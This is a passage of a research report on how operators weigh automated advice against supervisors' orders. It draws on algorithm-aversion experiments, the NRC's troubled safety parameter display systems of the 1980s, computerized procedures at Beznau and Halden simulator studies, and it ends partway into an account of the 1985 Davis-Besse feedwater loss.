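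Experience also has mixed effects on how people use automated advice. *Algorithm Augmented Work* describes an experiment in which IT support staff solved problems both manually and with an algorithmic tool. The tool's benefit rose with experience in the field, then fell. The proposed explanation is that experienced staff are better at spotting wrong predictions but also more inclined to reject right ones. If control rooms are similar, the most senior people on shift might be the most likely to dismiss a correct warning.

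Showing an aid's reasoning may not fix the problem. In the pension experiment, adding a rationale had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes research in which people questioned an algorithm more when they could see how it worked. Operators who need to understand the pump program's reasoning could, after seeing it, talk themselves out of following the advice.

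### When the boss disagrees

In most of these experiments, the machine's advice conflicted with gauges, written facts or the person's own opinion. The search for this report found no experiment that gave participants both a machine's recommendation and a contrary order from a superior. Such a study might exist in medicine, for example, where junior doctors use software while working under senior ones.

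The experiments closest to a conflict between an automated warning and a supervisor's order are in Tatlidil (2020). An algorithm and a human resources employee gave participants conflicting recommendations about hiring and about assigning employees to teams. Participants considered the human more trustworthy in all three experiments, but leaned towards the human's advice in only two. Tatlidil takes the third result as a sign that aversion to algorithms may disappear when people are not explicitly comparing the two. The human in these experiments was only an adviser, not the participants' supervisor.

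Other experiments include a superior, but the superior and a machine don't give conflicting instructions. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, in *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions*, ran four experiments with 1,701 participants, who followed unethical instructions more readily from a human supervisor than from an AI one. That suggests people defer more to human authority, at least when they have moral reasons to resist an instruction. But the AI in these experiments was a supervisor, so we can learn little from them about a program with no authority, such as the one monitoring the pump.

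A superior can also push people to rely on automated advice. Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants made decisions with AI advice and others, acting as managers, set their bonuses. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that managers often gave smaller bonuses to decision-makers who had departed from the advice, even when human judgment had produced a better result. ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that the managers wanted people to follow the AI even when its advice was poor. Decision-makers relied on the AI because they feared losing money.

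An observer could easily have mistaken those decision-makers' caution about the manager for trust in the machine. The personal penalty is the same as in the pump calculation, but here it falls on people who reject the advice. An operator's apparent trust in a system may therefore change as soon as a new shift manager arrives, and experiments without a boss may misjudge how much people will rely on the same aid at work.

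Superiors also influence people by example. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) studies attitudes towards breaking a norm set this way. In its scenario, a fictional employee sees that a superior usually consults an AI tool, or usually consults a senior analyst, and the employee then does the opposite. The superior never gives an order, so the employee is unconventional but not disobedient.

What people do under social pressure may also differ from what they believe. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral judgments after a human majority or an AI had disagreed with them. Those facing the human majority often agreed aloud, then gave different answers on individual forms. AI answers alone had little influence, but participants who read the AI's reasoning changed their actual judgments. An operator might likewise accept the shift manager's order aloud while still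 believing that the seal is failing. To detect this, researchers would have to record whether operators stopped the pump and also ask them privately what they thought of the warning.

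## What happened when nuclear plants installed safety displays?

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required nuclear plants to install a safety parameter display system (SPDS). American reactor crews received it in the 1980s, and some operators refused to use it. Nobody had measured how often the SPDS was wrong, whereas the experimenters in these studies knew the error rate of each aid. The SPDS summarized the plant's condition on a screen but did not recommend actions, so its history is better evidence about how crews come to trust a machine than about what they do when it contradicts a supervisor.

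### What the Three Mile Island crew could not see

Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open and coolant began to escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received its signal to close, so the crew believed it had closed. The water level looked high in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, so the crew cut back the emergency cooling water. But the pressure had fallen so far that coolant was boiling in the reactor, and part of the core later melted. The crew had gauges for pressure and temperature, but no display that combined them to make the boiling obvious.

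Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues (1989), in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, write that the SPDS was required because control rooms gave crews no overview. The instruments were scattered around the room and mostly described single components, so crews had trouble comparing readings taken at the same moment. The layout also encouraged them to fixate on a few readings and investigate irrelevant faults while the plant's safety functions were at risk.

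The presidential commission on the accident recommended bringing state-of-the-art technology into control rooms. According to *Safety parameter display system*, a progress statement given at a conference, the response was to add new equipment rather than rebuild the rooms. The display system (SPDS) would stand among the existing panels, and the crew would use it with their new member, the shift technical advisor.

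An SPDS collects the few readings that matter most for five safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, cooling the core, keeping the coolant system intact, controlling radioactivity and maintaining the containment. The better systems gave an operator a current overview of all five within ten seconds. NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)*, a chapter of the agency's review plan from 1984, describes the main purpose as helping the crew judge the plant's safety in an emergency and decide whether they need to act to protect the core.

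### Plants install first and the regulator checks later

The NRC issued the requirement at the end of October 1980, as part of a long list of changes prompted by the accident. Progress was slow. In May 1982 an NRC advisory committee wrote that plants had been "understandably reluctant" to start improvements before they knew what further requirements might follow. It thought the usual practice of writing requirements as explicitly as possible had failed. It supported a plan to make plants adopt the new systems in some form and use the detailed technical reports only as guides.

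The NRC's *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982), sent to every plant that December, put this approach into effect. It described the SPDS in general terms and let each plant negotiate its own schedule. Plants could install a display without prior approval, because the NRC did not want its reviews to cause delay. Before installation, NRC staff looked at a plant's safety analysis only to see whether the display raised a serious safety question or the analysis was seriously inadequate, and they left the full check until afterward.

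This probably put screens into control rooms sooner. But it meant operators could be the first to discover a display's faults, while using it to run a reactor.

In the second half of 1985, NRC staff visited six plants to find out how thorough those later checks needed to be. The visits began a month after an emergency at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, during which the SPDS was out of service. According to NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System Malfunctions* (1986), five of the six plants were under orders or license conditions to have a working display. All five had declared theirs operational, but two of the five displays were not.

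Three of the six plants had serious problems keeping their safety displays available. None of the three kept records of the display's performance, so the inspectors had to rely on what users and technicians told them. One person said, "The system has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure." Half of the plants had invalid data or alarms that could mislead users, usually because nobody had updated the software when the plant changed. At one plant, technicians were still debugging the software while the display was supposedly in service. The inspectors noted that plants normally tag a broken instrument as out of service and repair it, but that this plant had not done so with its display.

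Some operators told the inspectors that they did not trust the display and would not use it under any circumstances. They had seen the display conflict with instruments they knew to be sound, or stop working altogether. The NRC considered them justified in avoiding displays that gave invalid data. In laboratory studies of algorithm aversion, by contrast, people rejected aids that outperformed them. Distrust seemed worse at plants where operators had not actively helped design the system.

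Management made the problem worse at two plants. At one, managers showed little interest in fixing an obviously useless system and put nobody in charge of it. At the other, several senior managers said the display was only an aid and that using it was optional, whatever the condition of the plant. The operators interviewed there did not know who, if anyone, was supposed to watch it. At a third plant, people outside the control room routinely changed or interrupted the crew's displays without telling them.

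The faulty data could also affect orders. Some plants sent SPDS readings to emergency centers outside the control room, where managers and engineers support the crew. A manager there might give an order based on a false reading that the operators could see was wrong by checking the original gauges. The operators would then have to contradict both the display and their superior.

### The review of 57 units

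By 1989 NRC staff had evaluated displays at 57 reactor units. The table below shows some of the results reported by Lapinsky and colleagues. One unit could have several faults, so the rows overlap.

| Finding | Units |
|---|---|
| Display concise enough | 37 of 57 |
| Continuous-display requirement met | 21 of 57 |
| Adequately reliable | 12 of 57 |
| Unacceptably slow to show changes in plant safety | 11 of 57 |
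| Inaccurate information | 9 of 57 |
| Frequent lockups | About 30% |

Only about one unit in five had an adequately reliable display, and some plants had told their operators not to use theirs at all. That instruction was a kind of precedence rule, since it settled in advance that the crew should go by other information. This was reasonable for a display that gave false readings, but it meant that the plant had spent years installing a safety aid that its staff could not use in an emergency.

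Some systems were so slow that they caused errors. A command could take from 30 seconds to several minutes, and the operator could not tell whether the computer was working on it or had crashed. Operators who retyped the command could lock the keyboard and disable the system for minutes or hours. Other systems collected plant data only when a user requested it, so users could mistake an old screen for current data.

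Some faults were harder to notice. If a screen refreshes every few seconds but the computer samples a reading only once a minute, the displayed number will look steady between samples even while the actual value is rising. Lapinsky and colleagues found that people could change the sampling rate on some systems without the operators' knowledge. The operators assumed that every number was updated each time the screen refreshed.

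NRC's *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989), a letter sent that April, gave plants 90 days to certify that their displays met the requirements, promise modifications, or explain why they could do neither. It listed 12 units with fully satisfactory displays, including four at Hatch and Susquehanna, two of the six plants visited in 1985. The NRC had not disclosed which of the six had the worst displays in 1985, so it is unclear whether the displays at Hatch and Susquehanna had improved since then or had never been bad.

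*Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective by NRC staff in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that the agency had conducted about 50 audits by 1988, and that about 70% of the displays utilities had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement. These audits must overlap heavily with the 57-unit review, so the two sets of numbers are not independent. The 70% figure also doesn't show how many displays crews distrusted, because a failure could be anything from a missing radiation reading to a screen that seldom worked.

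The audits uncovered no serious safety concerns. That is plausible, because crews still had their ordinary instruments alongside the SPDS. If nobody uses the display, the control room is roughly as it was before, and crews still lack the overview that the requirement was meant to provide.

### Two ways to lose an operator's trust

Reactors usually have several sensors for each important quantity, and an SPDS has to combine their readings into one number. Some systems averaged them without checking whether a sensor had failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that three coolant pressure sensors read 2,200 pounds per square inch and a fourth has failed and reads zero. The average, 1,650, could suggest a serious leak at a plant that has none.

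A failed sensor can also hide a real leak. If the true pressure falls to 1,400 while one of the four sensors is stuck at 2,200, the average is 1,600, and the plant looks safer than it is. A reading of zero on an ordinary gauge is suspicious, but an average of 1,600 or 1,650 looks like a genuine measurement.

Software can avoid this by comparing the sensors before averaging them. In the first example, it would find that one reading is far from the other three, discard it and display 2,200. With only two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so it has to mark the value as doubtful. Comparison fails when all the sensors share a fault, such as the failing power supply in the pump example.

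The other fault was in an alarm for a failed shutdown, a dangerous situation in which the reactor should have shut down but is still producing power. On one system, this alarm was lit whenever the reactor was running normally. Such an alarm has to check both whether a shutdown has been called for and whether power is still high. If it checks only for high power, it will stay lit during normal operation.

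Such an alarm never misses a failed shutdown, but it gives a false alarm in every hour of normal running. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the chance that a warning is true equals the base rate, and the crew learns nothing from seeing the light on. The light might still be useful just after a shutdown signal, when it should go out. But the operator would have to notice that a light they had learned to ignore was still on.

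A crew would see the false shutdown alarm on the first day, but the averaging fault appears only when a sensor fails, so they could use the display for months before it misled them. The averaging fault is probably more dangerous, since operators would have had time to start relying on the display.

### What the trusted systems had in common

In their reviews, Lapinsky and colleagues found that plants whose operators trusted the display had tested it with operators, validated its data, trained crews before putting it into service, and used it every day. No experiment separated the effects of these practices, and a well-run plant might do all four and also maintain its computers better. Still, each practice is plausibly connected to the failures at other plants.

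Testing with operators can reveal that a screen loads too slowly or omits something they need, while designers can still change it. Validation catches the failed sensor's reading before it is included in the average. Training before launch matters because a bad first encounter can do harm, as in the emergency-vehicle experiment. A crew that first uses a display while technicians are still debugging it may reasonably conclude that it is unreliable, and may not go back to it after it improves.

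Daily use is perhaps the least obvious of the four, since regulators wanted the SPDS mainly for emergencies. Crews that consult the display during normal operation become faster at reading it, and they can learn where it goes wrong by comparing it with gauges they already trust. Operators have little time to learn to use the display during an accident, and at three of the six plants visited in 1985, operators felt that their training on the SPDS had been inadequate.

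### Did the display improve decisions?

A reliable display can still fail to help operators. The best early evidence comes from *Evaluation of safety parameter display concepts*, a study by EPRI and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Licensed utility operators who were retraining on a plant simulator faced seven simulated accidents, and the researchers tried out two prototype displays.

D. D. Woods of Westinghouse described the results for the NRC in a paper attached to Dick's *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170, Emergency Response Facility Design and V&V Process* (1983). The researchers charted each crew's decisions step by step, from noticing a problem to checking whether the response had worked. They did not statistically compare crews with and without a display because the retraining program limited the study's design and crews differed too much in their strategies.

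Crews easily detected the first failure but got into difficulty later, when an operator made a mistake or something else broke. They lacked feedback on their own actions, and once they had misjudged the plant's condition or carried out a step wrongly, they generally did not correct the error before the exercise ended. When they did, the instructor had usually stepped in, or the correction took as long as eight minutes.

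In the simulator, the safety parameter display system (SPDS) may have been most useful for correcting a crew that already knew it had a problem. This differs somewhat from its official purpose, as an NRC paper, *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept*, describes the SPDS as an aid to detection. In one exercise, the crew had stopped the flow of water to a damaged steam generator, a large vessel in which heat from the reactor boils water. An operator then started another pump to fill the healthy generators, and it began feeding the damaged one as well. The supervisor discovered this from the display.

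The Westinghouse prototype was the more useful of the two. Operators consulted it 40 times, 36 of them successfully. Almost 30% of consultations across both prototypes were unsuccessful, and most of those involved the other prototype. That prototype updated its data only every 30 seconds, took 10 seconds to respond, and used logarithmic graphs that obscured peaks and rates of change. Some of these flaws were compromises specific to the prototype, so its poor results do not show that the concept was bad.

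Westinghouse was evaluating its own product and wanted the NRC to accept that no further tests with operators were necessary. According to Dick, the NRC staff's preliminary view was that the early tests were an adequate basis for the design but might not remove the need to test the finished display.

Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, found that operators without a safety display did better than those with one. The 20 participants were current or former operators of a test reactor in Idaho, averaging about nine years' experience. Each tried to control six simulated malfunctions, such as a stuck valve or a ruptured steam generator tube, using a touch-screen control panel. Some had only this panel, while the others also had one of four safety displays, which showed the plant's condition as bars, a star, meters or a map of pressure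 against temperature.

Two examiners who license reactor operators classified every action as desirable, ineffective or undesirable, and noted whether it was part of the standard response. Desirable actions earned 2 or 3 points, while ineffective and undesirable ones lost between 1 and 3. Operators with only the control panel averaged 94 points, those with the bar display averaged 70, and the other three groups averaged between 40 and 48. The difference between the control-panel group and the rest was statistically significant.

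But the control panel was unlike any in a real control room of the time. It put all the controls and readings the operator needed on one screen, so it was itself a type of safety display, as Blackman and Gilmore acknowledge. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a second overview to a good first one. They think scores fell most likely because operators had to divide their attention between two screens. At Three Mile Island, where the readings were scattered around the room, a single overview might have had the opposite effect.

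The result has other weaknesses. Each condition had only four operators, and scores varied widely within each group. The scoring also gave operators more points for taking more helpful actions, even if fewer would have been enough. When Blackman and Gilmore measured how well operators kept the plant within its limits, they found significant differences in only two of the six malfunctions, and the group without a safety display did better in only one of these. They tested each reading and malfunction separately, so one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

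The NRC therefore had little evidence for estimating how much any such aid would reduce errors. In *Task I.D*, the agency calculated the benefit of a related device, which indicates which safety systems are out of service. It assumed the device would reduce operator errors by about 2% on average and expected no discernible difference at some plants. It warned that the real benefit could vary widely.

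### Who used the display, and to correct whom

In the Westinghouse exercises, the display had the most influence when the shift supervisor used it. One supervisor stood beside it for almost all of the first 18 minutes of an accident. Another kept returning to it as he moved around the room. Blackman and Gilmore suggest that the loss of performance in their experiment may not matter if the person watching the display is a supervisor who is not working the controls. That seems sensible, since a supervisor needs an overview more and has fewer competing tasks. However, neither study tested the idea by giving the display to supervisors in some exercises and to operators in others.

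The display therefore mostly helped supervisors direct operators. The supervisor who saw water flowing to the damaged steam generator could order the operator to stop it. In another exercise, a reactor operator used the display to discover that a fellow operator had misread a gauge and wrongly reported a steam generator as empty. Woods describes no exercise in which an operator cited the display to challenge a supervisor's order, and the NRC's inspectors asked operators whether they trusted the display, not whether they would disobey anyone because of it.

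An operator who would never use a display is unlikely to defy a shift manager because of what it shows. But fixing every fault that the auditors found would not necessarily make operators willing to defy a manager, because the plant could still punish them for disobeying.

Whether the organization has told people to use the display also matters. At the plant where managers called it optional, an operator who pointed to the screen in an argument with the shift manager would have had little support. As with alarms, the operator's position is stronger when written procedures call for the display. The U.S. Department of Energy took this approach when it helped Russia and Ukraine develop safety displays for Soviet-designed reactors, pairing them with new emergency instructions based on symptoms a crew can observe. At three of the six American plants visited in 1985, by contrast, nobody had defined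 the display's role in an emergency or who should use it.

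## How have crews used computerized procedures and AI advice since then?

Computerized emergency procedures recommend the crew's next step, which the safety displays of the 1980s did not do. The pump program also made recommendations, but computerized procedures apply instructions that the plant's management has already approved. The supervisor may be the person who reads the screen and gives its recommendation to the operator as an order. An operator who doubts the recommendation then has to contradict both the computer and the supervisor.

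### Paper procedures that did not fit the emergency

In an emergency, reactor crews follow written procedures step by step. Typically, the left column of a step gives a check or an action, such as confirming that a pump is running, and the right column gives the response if the check fails. Some steps send the crew to another procedure. The computerized versions kept this format and some of its weaknesses, so it helps to know what crews do when a paper procedure is wrong for the situation.

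Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, observed crews on training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, some regular shift crews and some made up of other staff, faced two emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover. The researchers analyzed 38 runs.

In the first emergency, high-pressure reactor coolant leaked through faulty valves into a low-pressure cooling system and then out of the containment. The second plant had written instructions for this accident, but its procedures did not lead eight of its nine crews to them. One step sent crews to those instructions only if there was radiation in a neighboring building. Six crews passed that step before the radiation appeared, and two took a path that never reached it.

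All nine crews still found the problem in the low-pressure system. Seven found it early by working out where the water filling a relief tank could be coming from. Five had become suspicious because the containment was less humid and less radioactive than it would have been with an ordinary leak. For seven crews, the videotape shows who first realized that this was not an ordinary leak. It was the shift supervisor in three crews, the supervising operator who led the crew through the procedures in two, and an operator at the panels in two. In one crew, the shift supervisor saw that the relief tank had ruptured but never mentioned it, and the crew found the source much later.

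The second emergency combined a loss of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, with a leaking relief valve on the pressurizer. At the first plant, a written caution allowed crews to start safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor's cooling system, if conditions "degrade". Conditions got worse, but six of the eight crews said afterward that they thought they had to wait until an explicit criterion was met, such as the water level in the reactor vessel falling below 40%. By then, the risk of core damage would have been higher. One crew leaned towards starting the injection, but its shift technical advisor (STA) said to wait.

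Although these crews were allowed to use their judgment, most did not. A similar caution might have little effect on the pump operator, who would probably find it easier to act on a specified reading. This may vary by plant, since some crews at the second plant treated a pressurizer level below 17% as a degraded condition that justified considering injection.

Crews at the second plant also had to decide whether to skip instructions. Just after restoring feedwater, they returned to a procedure that told them to close the valves the water was flowing through. All eight crews that went through the procedure left the valves open. Another step required safety injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. The seven crews that reached this step with pressure below that limit all decided against injection because they thought their own rapid cooling of the plant had lowered the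 pressure.

Five of the seven crews were right, but in the other two crews' runs the relief valve was still leaking. In one of these, a reactor operator had asked about safety injection when the pressure fell, and the shift supervisor ruled out a leak. The STA later noticed that the coolant had come too close to boiling, which met a separate criterion for injection, and the crew started it. The case closely resembles the pump example, in that a supervisor dismissed a valid warning and the crew recovered because someone else kept checking the readings, although here the warning was a written criterion rather than a computer's advice.

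Crews could also make mistakes by following the procedure. One crew started safety injection as soon as the pressurizer level fell below 4%, as the procedure required, although there was no leak. Another crew met the same criterion and hesitated. Its STA argued that the cooling explained the low level. The supervising operator agreed, but added that "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble". The crew decided to inject only if they could not maintain the level, and it recovered. The operator had good technical reasons for departing from the procedure but still worried about the personal consequences.

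Splitting up the work also seems to have helped. In the two versions of the leak emergency, six crews had some members look for the leak while the others continued the procedure. These crews reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. But the crews chose their own arrangements, so better crews may have been more likely to split up.

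### How a computer works through a procedure

In the late 1990s the Beznau nuclear plant in Switzerland added a computerized procedure system, a new alarm system and graphic displays to its conventional control rooms. Roth and O'Hara (2002) describe the results in *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, a report for the NRC.

With paper procedures, the supervisor reads out each step, and the operators at the panels call back the readings needed to answer it. The computerized system takes those readings from the plant computer, evaluates the step, marks it as satisfied or violated, and displays the readings behind the result. If the step is violated, the system also displays the contingency instructions from the right-hand column. A prompt at the bottom of the screen shows the recommended next move, such as continuing to the next step or switching to another procedure.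 The system also tracks conditions that apply throughout the emergency, which people working from paper have to remember.

The supervisor clicks the prompt to move on. He can override the recommendation and go to any step in any procedure. The computer cannot operate equipment, so when a step calls for action, the supervisor has to tell an operator to carry it out.

This makes the system advisory, but its advice can still be wrong. The software applies the criteria as written to the readings it receives. A supervisor may know that a criterion does not suit the situation or that a sensor has failed.

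### Three wrong recommendations at Beznau

Roth and O'Hara observed five crews of Beznau operators on a simulator in Pennsylvania between July and September 1997. Each crew dealt with four accidents: a broken steam line, a ruptured steam generator tube, a small coolant leak and a total loss of feedwater. The computer's recommendations were usually appropriate, and the crews noticed in all three cases where they were not.

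| Computer's recommendation | Why it was wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue safety injection | A reading had to be "stable or increasing", but was falling slightly because the plant was cooling down | Shift engineer |
| Cool the plant faster | The software used the average cooling rate over the past hour, and the current rate was higher | Operators at the panels |
| Switch to the procedure for a reactor that has failed to shut down | A power sensor had failed and was reading high | The crew, when a step called for emergency boron |

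In the first case, the crew went through the same loop of steps twice without meeting the criterion for stopping the injection. The shift engineer, whose role was like that of an STA, concluded from the graphic displays and ordinary gauges that stopping was safe. After a discussion, the supervisor agreed and told the crew that they could restart the injection if necessary, which would have limited the harm from a mistake. The crew checked once more before stopping the injection.

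The second case depended on a calculation. The plant was not allowed to cool by more than 55 degrees in an hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that it had cooled at 20 degrees an hour for 40 minutes and then at 66 degrees an hour for 20 minutes. The total for that hour would be about 35 degrees, which is within the limit. But if the faster rate continued, the total for the previous hour would pass 55 degrees after another 26 minutes, even if the crew did nothing more to cool the plant.

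In the exercise, the software found the past hour's cooling acceptable and recommended releasing steam to cool the plant further. The supervisor asked the operators to do so, but they objected because they could see that the recent cooling rate was above 60 degrees an hour and that safety injection was already cooling the plant rapidly. The crew discussed it and overrode the computer.

These operators resisted both a computer's recommendation and a supervisor's instruction. But the supervisor was only passing on the computer's result, so his instruction added no independent evidence about the pump calculation. He was also willing to discuss the instruction. A supervisor who had personally decided to cool the plant faster, or who had a deadline, might have been harder to persuade.

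In the third case, the supervisor may have entered the wrong procedure without realizing it. The false reading had replaced the usual prompt for the next step with a prompt to switch procedures, and he apparently clicked it out of habit. He later remembered the computer switching by itself, which it could not do. The screen marked the reading as poor-quality data, but he did not notice. The shift engineer had known all along that the danger was false, but did not know that the crew had changed procedures until they reached the fourth step of the new one, which was to add boron to the coolant to suppress the chain reaction.

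Three successes out of three would give too favorable a picture, because the training instructor told Roth and O'Hara that other crews had followed the cooling recommendation, wrongly in his view. There was at least one other report of a crew following inappropriate advice. Nobody counted how often this happened, so the study can't provide an error rate.

The conditions were also unusual because the crews were in their first week of simulator training with the new systems, the software still had faults, and the accidents were deliberately simple. The researchers did not compare crews using the computer with similar crews using paper, but they noted that someone following the paper procedures literally could have made the same mistakes.

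### What changed between supervisors and operators

With the new systems, operators could also act on some warnings without waiting for an order. After a reactor shutdown, the new alarm panel alerted them if an automatic safety system had failed to start. The plant had instructed them in advance to start it manually, without getting the supervisor's approval or even informing him first. In the exercises they did this, usually telling him afterward.

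This independence could leave the supervisor uninformed. In one exercise, operators spotted a broken steam line, partly from the alarms, and closed valves to isolate it, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time his computer reached the step that checked for a break, the readings were normal again, and he finished the exercise without knowing about the break. The shift engineer discovered it from the alarm history when he arrived.

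No harm resulted, because the operators had already dealt with the break. But a supervisor in this position could give a bad order in good faith. With paper procedures, he has to keep asking for readings, which lets everyone follow his progress. The computer displayed the readings, so he no longer had to ask. One supervisor said he sometimes had to repeat an instruction before the operators noticed it. Another asked them for readings already on his screen so the whole crew would hear the answer. Several crews said their communication had improved by the fourth day of training.

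Operators at the panels also had more attention to spare. Most thought they understood the plant better than before because they no longer spent the emergency reading out numbers, but a couple felt they had lost track of the overall situation. Roth and O'Hara suggest that a crew may catch more errors if the supervisor follows the procedure while operators study alarms and gauges, provided they tell each other what they find. The second and third cases are consistent with this. Adding a second student did not help in Skitka's experiments, but both students watched the same instruments.

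The crews did not think they needed to understand how the software worked. They judged it by its past accuracy and preferred to check results against the panels rather than read the computer's detailed reasoning. This was sensible, because the reasoning used the same readings as the result. One operator said he would keep comparing the new alarms with the old ones until the designers had fixed the known errors. As with the American safety displays, one crew thought the graphic displays had gone into the plant too early and that bugs had made some colleagues skeptical.

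### Halden's challenge to the laboratory

Laboratory research predicts that more automation makes operators worse at handling its failures, but observing five crews cannot show whether this is true. A review of 18 studies found that as machines take over more of a task, people generally perform better and have less work while the machine functions, but perform worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Few of the studies involved professional operators doing realistic work.

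The Halden Reactor Project, an international research program based in Norway, has a control room simulator for testing such operators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists a series of experiments there, starting with one in 1997 on trust in automation and including others on automated procedures and teamwork. Jamieson and Skraaning call their path through this research a "road to disillusionment".

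Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, and did not find the expected trade-off. Licensed operators know the process well and have several sources of information, so they may be better able than laboratory participants to take over when automation fails. If so, the finding that students missed problems their aid had not announced is a poor guide to how a reactor crew would perform.

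Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who are proponents of the lumberjack effect, accept in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the degree of automation made no difference in the Halden study, but argue that the study did not properly test their prediction. Automation has to help crews when it works before its failure can leave them worse off than less automation would, so an experiment in which it did neither is weak evidence about this trade-off.

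In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question whether designers should rely on a model with such doubtful predictive value. A cautious reading is that the laboratory effect is real in the tasks where researchers found it, but nobody has shown how large it is in a control room. A plant introducing an automated adviser would do better to test its own crews on failures than to assume either result.

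The Halden experiments also give a reason not to treat the crew as a single user. In one analysis, the effect of a handheld device on people's understanding of the process depended strongly on their role in the crew, which an average for the whole crew would have hidden. An adviser that only the supervisor can see might leave the supervisor and the operators with different understandings of the plant's condition, as happened with the broken steam line at Beznau.

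In three other Halden studies on a simulated pressurized water reactor, crews took initiatives of their own while following emergency procedures. Most of these initiatives improved plant safety, although some harmed it. Crews that followed the procedures more strictly performed worse, which fits the earlier finding that emergencies often fall partly outside what the procedures cover. This does not show that telling a strict crew to improvise would help. How much freedom crews took was related to the practices of their home plants, which may also have differed in training.

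### From computerized procedures to AI advice

American plants were slow to install digital aids in their control rooms. The NRC had guidance for reviewing computerized procedures by 2000, when it published O'Hara's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems*. Yet Boring's 2014 Idaho National Laboratory paper, *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, describes existing US control rooms as largely analog or mechanical. Plants had focused their digital upgrades on non-safety systems, such as turbine controls, because those upgrades did not require extensive license changes.

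A year later, Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe (2015) reported in *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms* that plants typically replaced aging analog equipment with digital equipment that did the same job. A digital gauge that only replaces an analog one gives a crew no new advice to disagree about. These accounts are more than a decade old, so they do not establish which aids US crews have in 2026.

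Evidence on AI advice comes from a different industry. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. After an hour of training, they spent an hour on three equipment failures of increasing difficulty. One group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms, a second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority, a third had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had on-screen procedures and suggestions from an AI system.

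Many people in the fourth group ignored the AI and used the procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time to work through the full text. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. The AI's advice largely duplicated the procedures, but people who tried to follow both sometimes became confused, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

When the AI's advice seemed to contradict an approved procedure, these participants followed the procedure, though often the two didn't actually conflict. This fits the idea that operators want backing from something other than the machine. The explanation may also be simpler, since the participants had first used the AI only about an hour earlier and reading two sets of instructions takes longer than reading one. Designers could reduce the confusion by having the AI state which procedure step each suggestion belongs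 to.

During the hardest failure, participants were supposed to call a supervisor for instructions, though some forgot. Several alarms were active, and he told them to concentrate solely on the reactor alarm, but no participant did so.

This is close to the conflict in the pump example, but it does not show that operators put alarms above supervisors. Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed the participants, so many may have been distracted and not deliberately disobeying. The participants were also mostly students, with no job to lose and no shift manager to face the next day. Attending to a second alarm is also a much milder form of disobedience than stopping a pump that a manager has ordered to keep running.

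The supervisor's instruction was about which alarm to watch, not whether to follow the AI, so the experiment did not test what people do when an AI adviser and a superior disagree. It also did not use the much more capable models of 2026. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but their advice could still appear to contradict a procedure.

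## What did nuclear operators do when doubts met pressure to carry on?

Participants in the simulator experiments lost very little by stopping unnecessarily. Events at two American nuclear plants, Davis-Besse in 1985 and Watts Bar in 2015, show what crews did when caution meant days of lost production or a missed schedule. Neither crew had a working automated warning that contradicted an order. Davis-Besse's safety display was broken, and at Watts Bar the doubts came from the operators themselves. The two cases therefore show how people in command respond to other people's doubts, but provide only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a machine.

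### Davis-Besse loses its feedwater

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. At Davis-Besse, the coolant, which is water circulating through the reactor, carries this heat to two steam generators, where feedwater boils and takes it away. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators boil dry and the coolant heats up. Its pressure rises until relief valves open and coolant escapes. If nothing replaces the lost coolant, the core is eventually uncovered and the fuel is damaged.

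The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes how the event began in the early hours of June 9, 1985. A main feedwater pump stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Valves in the main steam lines then closed when they should not have, cutting off the steam that drove the other main pump.

The plant still had its auxiliary feedwater system, which starts automatically when the steam generators run low on water. An operator got the shift supervisor's permission to start it by hand slightly early, but he pressed the wrong pair of buttons. Those buttons signaled a broken steam line at both steam generators, so the system shut off their water. He had almost nothing to gain by acting early, because the automatic signal for one generator came four seconds before he pressed the buttons and the signal for the other came five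 seconds after. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute. By then both auxiliary pumps had run too fast and tripped, and the valves that should have reopened stayed shut.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:35:00 | One main feedwater pump stops |
| 1:35:30 | The reactor shuts down automatically |
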